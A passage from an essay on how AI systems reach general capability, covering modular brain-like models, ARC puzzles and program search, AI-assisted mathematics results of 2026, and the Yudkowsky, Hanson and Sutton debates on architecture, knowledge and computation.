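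Of the six models that Han and colleagues studied, the one with the sharpest divisions reached the required accuracy on the fewest tasks. That model, OLMo-2-32B, had 5.9 times as much overlap within domains as across them, and it reached the required accuracy on 35 of the 46 tasks. Qwen2.5-72B had a ratio of 4.1 and reached it on all 46. These figures give no sign that sharper divisions make a model better, though six models are far too few to settle the matter, and they also differ in size and training data.

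A better test is to build the divisions into a model and see whether it performs better. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, using small existing language models, including Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They divided each layer into four experts, with one each for language, logic and social reasoning. The fourth, called "world", was based on a brain network that is active when people daydream, remember or imagine the future.

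Training had three stages. In the first, only the experts learned, from 3,055 examples chosen to bias each expert towards its own domain. In the second, the experts stayed fixed while the router learned which of them to use. In the third, the whole model trained on a large collection of ordinary instructions. Nothing in this last stage required the experts to keep their roles, but the router still sent arithmetic mostly to the logic expert and social situations mostly to the social one.

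*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that removing the logic expert caused large drops in scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Users can also steer the model by making the router favour one expert, for example social over logical reasoning. Both features help people who want to understand or control what a model does.

The gains in ability were smaller. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones and with models that had experts but no brain-like roles, all trained on the same amount of data. On four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, the brain-like version matched or beat the other expert models. The 1-billion-parameter model gained significantly from its brain-like roles, but the 3-billion-parameter model differed significantly from its comparison models on only some tests. Some of the higher scores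 come from trying the model with different experts removed and reporting the best result, which can only raise a score.

Brain-like divisions did no harm in these small models and sometimes helped. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in models with more than 3 billion parameters. The smallest model in the study by Han and colleagues has eight times as many, and it developed its divisions without this method. If large models already form the divisions they need, building them in might add very little.

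## ARC puzzles and mathematics: program search and trained models

A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions, so a high score on an ordinary test tells us little about how it handles unfamiliar problems. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to avoid this problem. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns and AlphaZero's billions of training positions are examples from chess. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new task from very little experience.

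Each ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The rule might be to fill the holes in each shape, or to keep only the largest object. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and every cell of the answer must be right. The puzzles rely on things people learn very early, such as counting and the fact that objects hold together. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the rules of old puzzles shouldn't help much.

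### Finding a rule by listing programs

A computer can treat the rule as a short program and try programs until one fits all the examples. Take a toy language with four operations. Mirror swaps left and right, Flip swaps top and bottom, Turn rotates the grid clockwise by a quarter-turn, and Drop lets coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns. Here is a puzzle on grids of 2 × 2 cells:

| | Input | Output |
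|---|---|---|
| Example 1, top row | blue, black | black, black |
| Example 1, bottom row | black, black | black, blue |
| Example 2, top row | red, black | black, blue |
| Example 2, bottom row | blue, black | black, red |

In Example 1, the blue cell moves from the top left to the bottom right. None of the four one-step programs does that, but eight of the 16 two-step programs do. Mirror followed by Drop, for instance, moves the cell to the right and then down.

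Example 2 eliminates five of the eight. Mirror followed by Drop fails because the two coloured cells fill their column and cannot fall. The remaining three, Mirror–Flip, Flip–Mirror and Turn–Turn, all rotate the grid by half a turn, so they give the same answer for any new input.

This is brute-force search, and it has the usual weakness that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With four operations, there are about a million ten-step programs. A more realistic language with 100 operations has 100 million programs of only four steps.

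### Levin's rule

Counting steps ignores the fact that some programs take much longer to run than others, and some never stop. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that copes with this. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program that is l bits long a fraction 2^−l of the computer's time. (The fractions add up to no more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another.) If the right program needs t steps, it finishes once the whole search has taken about

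2^l × t steps

Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps therefore takes about a billion steps. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, so finding a 40-bit program with the same running time takes about 10^15. Levin's search requires no knowledge of the problem, and it is slower than the best program for the job only by a constant factor. But that factor is about 2^l for a program of l bits, which is too large for the search to be practical for most useful programs.

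Knowledge can change the share of search time each program gets. If a trained model gives the right program a probability P, and the search divides its time according to the model's probabilities, the search takes about t/P. By default, a 40-bit program gets about a trillionth of the time. If the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the search finishes about a billion times sooner, not counting the time spent running the model. The learned guidance in Cyc and AlphaZero's network help similarly, by moving effort towards more promising options.

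### From hand-written operations to model-written programs

Program search won the first public ARC contest, in 2020. The winner, Johan Wind, wrote more than a hundred operations by hand and had a program try combinations of them, which solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. The operations reflected a good deal of human judgement about which rules a puzzle-maker was likely to use, so only the search for combinations was brute force.

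*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, describes five years in which most AI methods made little headway. But brute force worked better on the puzzles than Chollet had hoped. The 2020 entries, nearly all of them program searches, had between them solved roughly half the hidden puzzles. In 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2. It left out puzzles that such searches could solve and used more rules that combine several steps or depend on context. This is effective against program search because, by Levin's rule, a program ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as much computation to find.

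Language models offered a different way to search. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each of the original puzzles, then ran them and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set of test puzzles. About 8,000 guesses per puzzle could achieve this because the model's training supplied the high P, even though Python has no special commands for ARC and the number of Python programs of a useful length is astronomical.

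The method still involved a lot of guessing. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added roughly three percentage points. If that trend had continued, going from 50% to 70% would have taken about 100 times as many programs.

OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern that December. A preview version scored 75.7% on the original puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. But in their paper on the new ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Chollet and colleagues reported that the released version of o3 scored only 3% on it in May 2025.

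### Small networks trained for the puzzles

Some of the more surprising results in 2025 came from tiny networks that can only solve puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language model that Han and colleagues studied. It scored 40.3% on the original ARC puzzles, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Inspired by the brain, its designers gave it two networks, one for slow, high-level planning and one for fast, detailed work.

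Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified the design in *Less is More* (2025). The Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network for both jobs. It keeps two sets of numbers, a current answer and some working notes, and updates them in turn:

notes ← f(notes, answer + puzzle)

answer ← f(answer, notes)

The same network, f, updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, then repeats the whole process. This repetition means a network with only two layers can do the work of a much deeper one. With its published settings, the network runs up to 336 times before it gives its final answer.

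The single network, with at most 7 million parameters, scored 44.6%, higher than the larger model with separate parts. The built-in division of labour was therefore unnecessary in this case. ARC Prize had already tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that its two-part design contributed little, while repeatedly revising the answer contributed a lot.

However, developers trained these networks on the example pairs of the puzzles they would face, along with many altered copies with different colours or rotated grids, so the networks had more than a few examples of each puzzle to learn from. Most of the search for a rule therefore took place during gradient descent, which searched through weights instead of programs. The networks also did poorly on harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, gives the Tiny Recursive Model 45% on the original set but only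 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### General models overtake the specialists

ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and cost about 20 cents per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, a general language model from Anthropic, already scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. General models went from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months on puzzles that ARC Prize had designed to defeat brute force.

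Contest entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, have also improved a great deal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles therefore no longer require a giant commercial model.

By then ARC Prize had moved on to games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

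An early preview of these games suited brute-force search because it allowed up to 96,000 steps in each game, enough to explore a small game quite thoroughly. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a map of every screen it has reached and systematically works through the untried actions on each one. But the full benchmark compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people take, so a player that tries everything gets a low score even if it eventually wins.

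On this measure, the new models look nothing like brute force. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

Astra may still have searched a lot in its reasoning before each move. An action count can't show this, and OpenAI keeps the model's full reasoning private, but Astra's notes give some idea of what it was doing. It developed a compact notation for the objects in a game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. One note was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving some coloured mechanisms. A player who has worked out a game's rules can test a plan without making the moves.

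Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's notation looks like what Marcus had in mind, but the model came up with it during the game, whereas Cyc's staff had to write nearly every symbol themselves.

Success at the games doesn't establish general intelligence, as ARC Prize itself points out. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle.

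### The gap between test setups

GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 70.3% and 100%, because ARC Prize tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory tools, which carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
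|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Neither setup contains a navigation module, a planner or any knowledge of the games. Memory made the difference, and it is useful for almost any long task. OpenAI had noticed with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that the standard setup at that time discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of the history, so the model struggled to learn as it played. Changing both settings roughly tripled its score, which had been 7.8% in the official test, according to The Decoder.

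Extra computing doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and about $19,000 in the adapted one. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it, so memory reduces the amount of search.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test is fairer. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes, and a common setup makes models from different companies easier to compare. But people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people.

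More elaborate additions have had mixed results. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own setup, compared with 30.16% with the standard one. But when ARC Prize examined a prize-winning entry in its 2026 contest, it found that the best run had all of the entry's additions switched off.

Models can also build the structure themselves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting where patrols would go. It also wrote a check that compared its predictions with what happened. These are specialised modules in the engineer's sense, but no engineer chose them. Some of them run search algorithms, so a model that does little searching among possible actions may still use a program to search extensively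 within a well-defined part of the problem.

### How a model and a proof checker work together

Mathematics has an advantage over both the puzzles and everyday reasoning, because a computer can check a complete proof with near certainty. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A model can therefore propose thousands of steps with little risk that the checker will accept a false proof.

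Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers are 2k and 2m, and the proof has to name a whole number that is half their sum. If the model proposes k + m, the remaining goal is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which a standard algebra command can prove. Lean would also accept k × m, but the remaining goal would then be 2k + 2m = 2km, which is false for most values of k and m, so the proof can't be completed from there.

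The checker can reject illegal steps and confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify which legal steps are useful. The trained model estimates that. Without this guidance, a program would be back to using something like the British Museum algorithm.

The best-documented example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* the following year. It adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. Goals that still need proving take the place of board positions, and Lean commands take the place of moves. A network suggests commands and estimates how many more steps a proof will take. When a command splits a goal into several, all of them need a proof, so AlphaProof scores the command by the hardest one.

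To get enough practice material, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many different ways, which gave about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on the proofs it found. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together the two programs scored one point less than a gold medal required. AlphaProof needed two or three days for its hardest problems, while the students had nine hours for all six. For those problems, it generated a huge number of variants and trained on them before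 returning to the original. AlphaProof therefore relied on extensive search as well as learned judgement.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language. As with ARC, a more general system soon overtook one built for the task. Proof checkers remained useful for confirming the results and for training. They have also become much easier to use now that AI systems can translate long proofs into code they can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a team of AI agents produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the same job took 30 hours.

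### Did AI solve the open problems of 2026 by brute force?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved about 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. The modest amount of computing involved suggests that the model did not rely on brute force, despite the number of results. OpenAI attributes almost all the results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens on average, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

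That is tiny compared with the number of possible proofs. If a proof is 10,000 tokens long and there are only two plausible choices for each token, there are about 10^3,010 possible texts, and 20 million tokens is enough to write only 2,000 of them. The model must have been very good at choosing which proofs to try.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about one in eleven. This is a search over problems instead of proofs, so we see mainly the problems that suited the model, but it is a very small search by the standards of this subject. Some results took much more work. OpenAI used a different procedure for the proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in certain regions where nobody had been able to rule them out.

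Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, meaning single objects that disprove a claim about all objects of some kind. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying one object after another, so if AI were succeeding by brute force, we might expect most of its results to be counterexamples.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at a wider set, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in 1992–2025 combined. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

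This is good evidence that AI isn't succeeding mainly by trying objects until one works. It doesn't rule out a large search through possible proofs, so the computing figures matter too. Those figures leave out the trial and error in training, which OpenAI hasn't described in as much detail as DeepMind did for AlphaProof.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A counterexample doesn't have to come from brute force either. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a point to another point by polynomial formulas. Some maps are reversible close to every point, in the sense that no two neighbouring points land in the same place. The conjecture claimed that if a polynomial map over the complex numbers has this property everywhere, it must be reversible as a whole. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with the AI model Claude Fable:

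F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversible. Anyone can confirm this with a few minutes of arithmetic. A short calculation, which gives the constant −2, shows that the map is reversible close to every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the example with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

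Finding it is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to succeed. For the calculation to come out constant, about 1,300 coefficients all have to be zero, but three polynomials of this degree in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^171 maps to try, and this example needs larger coefficients than that.

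Tao then explained the example in a way that makes it much less surprising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic usually has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the multiplication can't be reversed overall. But if the linear factor's root is different from the quadratic's roots, a small change can't mix them up, so the multiplication can be reversed among nearby polynomials. The remaining work is to restrict the pairs to a three-dimensional space that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space.

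As in Newell and Simon's chessboard-and-dominoes puzzle, a better description removes most of the search. But people worked out this description after the fact, so it isn't evidence of how Fable arrived at the formula.

Results are harder to understand after the fact when hundreds arrive at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the October release because it separates solving a problem from understanding the solution, and because mathematicians have limited attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is far more enthusiastic, but also thinks most of the value will come once somebody understands the new ideas. Neither argument implies that the model found its proofs by brute force, since a short, well-guided search can also produce a proof that is hard to read.

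### Elliptic curves, where the search is real

Some of the year's records did depend on extensive searching. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A line through two rational solutions (those whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions) usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

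In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. His technique starts from a surface that can be sliced into a family of curves, all with fairly high rank. A computer then searches the family for curves of even higher rank. Computing a rank is slow, so the program first counts each curve's solutions modulo small primes. Curves with unusually many solutions tend to have high rank, so the program concentrates on those. This heuristic can miss a high-rank curve.

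Raising the record from 28 to 29 took 18 years. In 2026 Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports. This took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li retook the record in October with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026). All of these searches were based on Elkies's technique, so a human idea still determined where to look. Here AI made the search much faster and better but did not replace it with insight.

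### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For some problems, researchers long believed that no insight could avoid an exponential search. The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n choices, which is about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40.

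Cleverer methods had already brought the worst case down to about 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n). Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, better methods could not bring that 0.39 arbitrarily close to zero, because every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term of the new running time as

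2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant factor. Since √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, the number multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both algorithms can also count how many choices of values work.

The number multiplying n shrinks extremely slowly, though. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, it would be:

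| Number of variables | Number multiplying n in the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 |
| 2^64 (about 10^19) | 0.75 |
| 2^256 (about 10^77) | 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 (about 10^308) | 0.31 |

Under these generous assumptions, the new method would overtake the old ones only beyond 2^512 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The real algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions). No computer could store such a problem, so the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis is an exhaustive search on any problem a computer can hold.

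The refutation therefore affects theory much more than practice. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments no longer work, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. Programs for problems like 3-SAT already use heuristics to solve many very large cases, because the cases engineers care about are rarely the hardest.

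It also doesn't help with every hard problem. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take about 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For example, if the translation turned n cities into n² variables, even 2^(0.3n²) steps would be far more than 2^n for more than a handful of cities.

The larger question of P versus NP is still open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is much slower than that. The question also applies to finding proofs, since Lean can check a proof quickly. If P equals NP, some method could find any reasonably short proof without an exponential search, although it might be too slow to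 use. If P doesn't equal NP, no method can do this for every statement, but AI could still do it for most of the statements that mathematicians want to prove.

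## Four views of the route to general intelligence

The main arguments about how to build general intelligence are older than the systems that now solve ARC puzzles and prove theorems, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty was designing many parts that work together. Lenat and Robin Hanson thought it was supplying enough knowledge. Rich Sutton thought computation mattered most. Minsky, and later Lenat and Marcus, wanted to combine different kinds of program.

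### Yudkowsky on interdependent parts

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that human intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on each other, as organs do, rather than from a single essence. A heart can't run down prey, but it supplies oxygen to the organs that do, and a person without one dies. Similarly, some parts of the mind do internal jobs, such as storing memories, that the other parts can't do without. Yudkowsky drew on the work of Cosmides and Tooby but went further, because the evolved programs they described mostly deal with outside problems such as cheats and predators.

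Part of the argument is that complicated organs can evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for them. If an eye needed five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene were present in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a working eye. If intelligence is also a complicated organ, the differences between a clever person and an average one are superficial, and AI researchers should study the machinery that everybody shares.

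Yudkowsky thought that most researchers had instead suffered from "physics envy". Physicists had explained many phenomena with a few equations, and AI researchers hoped to explain intelligence with one simple process. They tried logic, then parallel processing, then randomness, and dropped each idea when it didn't explain everything. One of his examples was EURISKO, which had produced impressive results with heuristics that could change themselves. Other programmers could have borrowed the idea as a tool, but they treated the program as a failed theory of intelligence, and even Lenat apparently didn't reuse its ideas in Cyc.

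Search trees, neural networks and semantic networks (diagrams that link concepts by labelled lines) did survive from one project to the next. Yudkowsky explained that they survived because each works on its own. Anyone can draw a semantic network on paper, for example, without first designing a memory or a sense of sight. These methods became popular because they were convenient, so their popularity is little evidence of whether they are the core of a mind.

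Yudkowsky wrote that "genericity is not the same as generality". We can apply a generic method to many problems, one at a time, whereas a general mind can handle many problems itself and use what it knows about one to solve another. AlphaZero, which came 15 years later, was generic but not general, since it needed a separate network for each game.

The brain's specialised regions support this view, and so did the record of AI up to 2002, when no single method had come close to general intelligence. But even if every general intelligence has many specialised parts, a designer may not have to supply them. Gradient descent is a generic method, yet language models trained with it formed specialised neurons for language and several kinds of reasoning that nobody had planned.

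Yudkowsky's own wording allowed for this. He wrote that neural networks could learn any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power. That limit loosened as computing power grew enormously. Predicting text turned out to draw on a great many skills, so a generic method applied to that one problem produced a good deal of generality.

So Yudkowsky was right that capable systems contain specialised parts, but he expected too little from methods that work alone. He also thought that intelligence without senses was a bad approach, because researchers had tried it and failed. He admitted that this reasoning was too general, since they had also tried intelligence without legs. The first version of ChatGPT, in 2022, worked only with text and could still hold a conversation on almost any subject, so sight evidently wasn't a precondition, though today's leading models process images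 too.

Other parts of the view are too vague to score. Yudkowsky held that an AI needs the right parts doing the right things, and that complexity for its own sake is useless. A supporter can blame any failure on the choice of parts. It's also unclear whether a language model with several stages of training, a memory and a set of software tools counts as one method or as the kind of system he wanted.

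### The 2008 debate and the defence of Cyc

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether an AI might go "foom", meaning that within weeks or hours it would make itself far more intelligent than anything else. Yudkowsky thought this likely at some point. He gave great weight to insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He thought that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that it had lacked insight.

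This can sound like the physics envy he had criticised six years earlier. The two positions are compatible, since designing a mind with many parts might itself take a few deep insights, and he had also said in the 2002 paper that an AI with any intelligence at all could use it to build more. But they are in tension, because the more separate parts a mind needs, the less any one insight can improve it, and the less reason there is to expect a sudden leap.

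Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson Lenat took from EURISKO, that architecture is overrated and AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, researchers should join forces on one large store of knowledge like Cyc instead of starting every project from scratch. Hanson knew the complaints about Cyc's logical language, its secrecy and its focus on answering questions instead of acting. He replied that any project of that size would provoke such disputes, and that none of Cyc's choices was obviously a serious mistake.

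Yudkowsky, who thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, answered with a list of his earlier essays. One of them compares words to levers. Hearing the word "dog" sets off a lot of hidden machinery in a person's mind. Typing the word into a database copies the lever without the machinery. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with this or the essays' other points.

Hanson made two testable predictions about Cyc. He said that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's statements and translate them into their own format. He also expected AI that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. By 2011 he allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Language models later learned from ordinary writing instead, and Cyc's millions of statements played no visible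 part in their success.

The more general claim that knowledge matters more than architecture has held up much better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for training language models and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text made training about 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

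This result may understate the value of the recipes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that do little in small models and a lot in large ones. In its made-up example, a mixture of experts raises training efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a small run but by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han's largest runs were a tenth the size of that small run. Their experiment still shows that the choice of text can matter more than the design of the model, at least at that size. This supports Lenat's premise about knowledge but not his method, since nobody had to translate the text into logic.

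### Hanson's many tools

Hanson also concluded that if architecture is overrated, a new architecture is less likely to set off a foom. A system that needs an enormous amount of knowledge has to collect it piece by piece, so its abilities should grow gradually.

By 2019 he had broadened this argument, as he explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought the key to intelligence was having many tools, each useful for a fairly wide range of tasks but not for everything. Most of what people learn at school or work is like this, as is most of what makes one company better than another. Innovation is similar. The best locomotives improved over decades through many small changes and a few larger ones. Even in mathematics, where a few elegant results seem to matter most, citations are spread over papers in much the same way as in other fields.

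Hanson suspected that people expect intelligence to be different because they picture a genius such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann might have had 100,000 things in his head that were better than other people's, though people are tempted to think he had about five.

Early success is more likely if human-level AI depends on one large discovery than if it needs many small steps. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over the next five years. If it instead needs 100 independent steps that take two years each on average, the random delays largely cancel out. The spread of the total is about 200/√100, or 20 years, and success within five years is practically impossible. That spread is 10% of the expected time, which matches Hanson's own rough figure for gradual progress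 of 10% more or less than expected.

The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. One training method improved translation, programming, image recognition and mathematics at about the same time, which means many of the steps happened together. Needing a large number of small tools doesn't guarantee slow progress if a single process can produce most of them.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours, and chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, but four chimpanzees together can't match the abilities of one human. A fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that the two brains have much the same architecture. In his view, modest improvements in watching others, imitating them, controlling the hands and making sounds let humans pass on what they had learned, and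 the resulting culture produced the rest of the difference.

I find Hanson's account of humans plausible, but it doesn't make sudden progress in machines much less likely. Culture took thousands of generations to accumulate because every child has to learn from the beginning. A program can read a library in weeks, and anyone can then copy the program.

In 2019 Hanson thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the current boom looked much like those of earlier decades. It's too early to judge his timeline strictly, but it now looks far too long. His comparison with earlier booms was wrong, because general models have since overtaken specialised programs on ARC puzzles and in mathematics competitions, and nothing similar happened in those booms.

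Hanson's expectation of fairly smooth progress has held up better, though not perfectly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares different curves for progress since 2023. On three of the four measures, the best fit had separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. That is a bigger departure from smooth progress than his argument would suggest, but it was spread over several companies and many months. Nothing so far has looked like a single AI racing ahead of the world in a few weeks.

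The evidence since the debate has also gone against Yudkowsky on computing power. He thought that the right algorithms might let a home computer of 2008 run a human-level mind, but actual progress has needed vastly more computing power than that.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods that work best in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computation, namely search and learning. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs because it helps immediately and is satisfying. Later the improvements level off, and a simpler method with more computation overtakes those programs.

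The argument depends on computation getting cheaper exponentially. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys nearly three times as much after three years, 32 times as much after ten and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Building in knowledge may well be the better choice for a three-year project, but it's usually a mistake for the field as a whole.

Sutton's evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess is a weaker example than the essay suggests, because Deep Blue also relied on a lot of hand-built chess knowledge. Later chess history fits his argument better, since Stockfish's developers removed its hand-made evaluation in 2024, after a trained network had proved stronger.

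Sutton also agreed with Yudkowsky that the contents of a mind are hopelessly complicated and that no simple principle will summarise them. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers need complicated designs, whereas Sutton thought they should stop trying to design the contents and build simple methods that can discover them. This is the main disagreement between their views, and the specialised neurons in language models support Sutton's.

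The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the successes Sutton admired also took a great deal of human ingenuity. The clearest case is convolution, which people built into the networks. People also designed the rest of each network and collected and labelled the pictures. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count the total cost, including this human work, the electricity and the special chips. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

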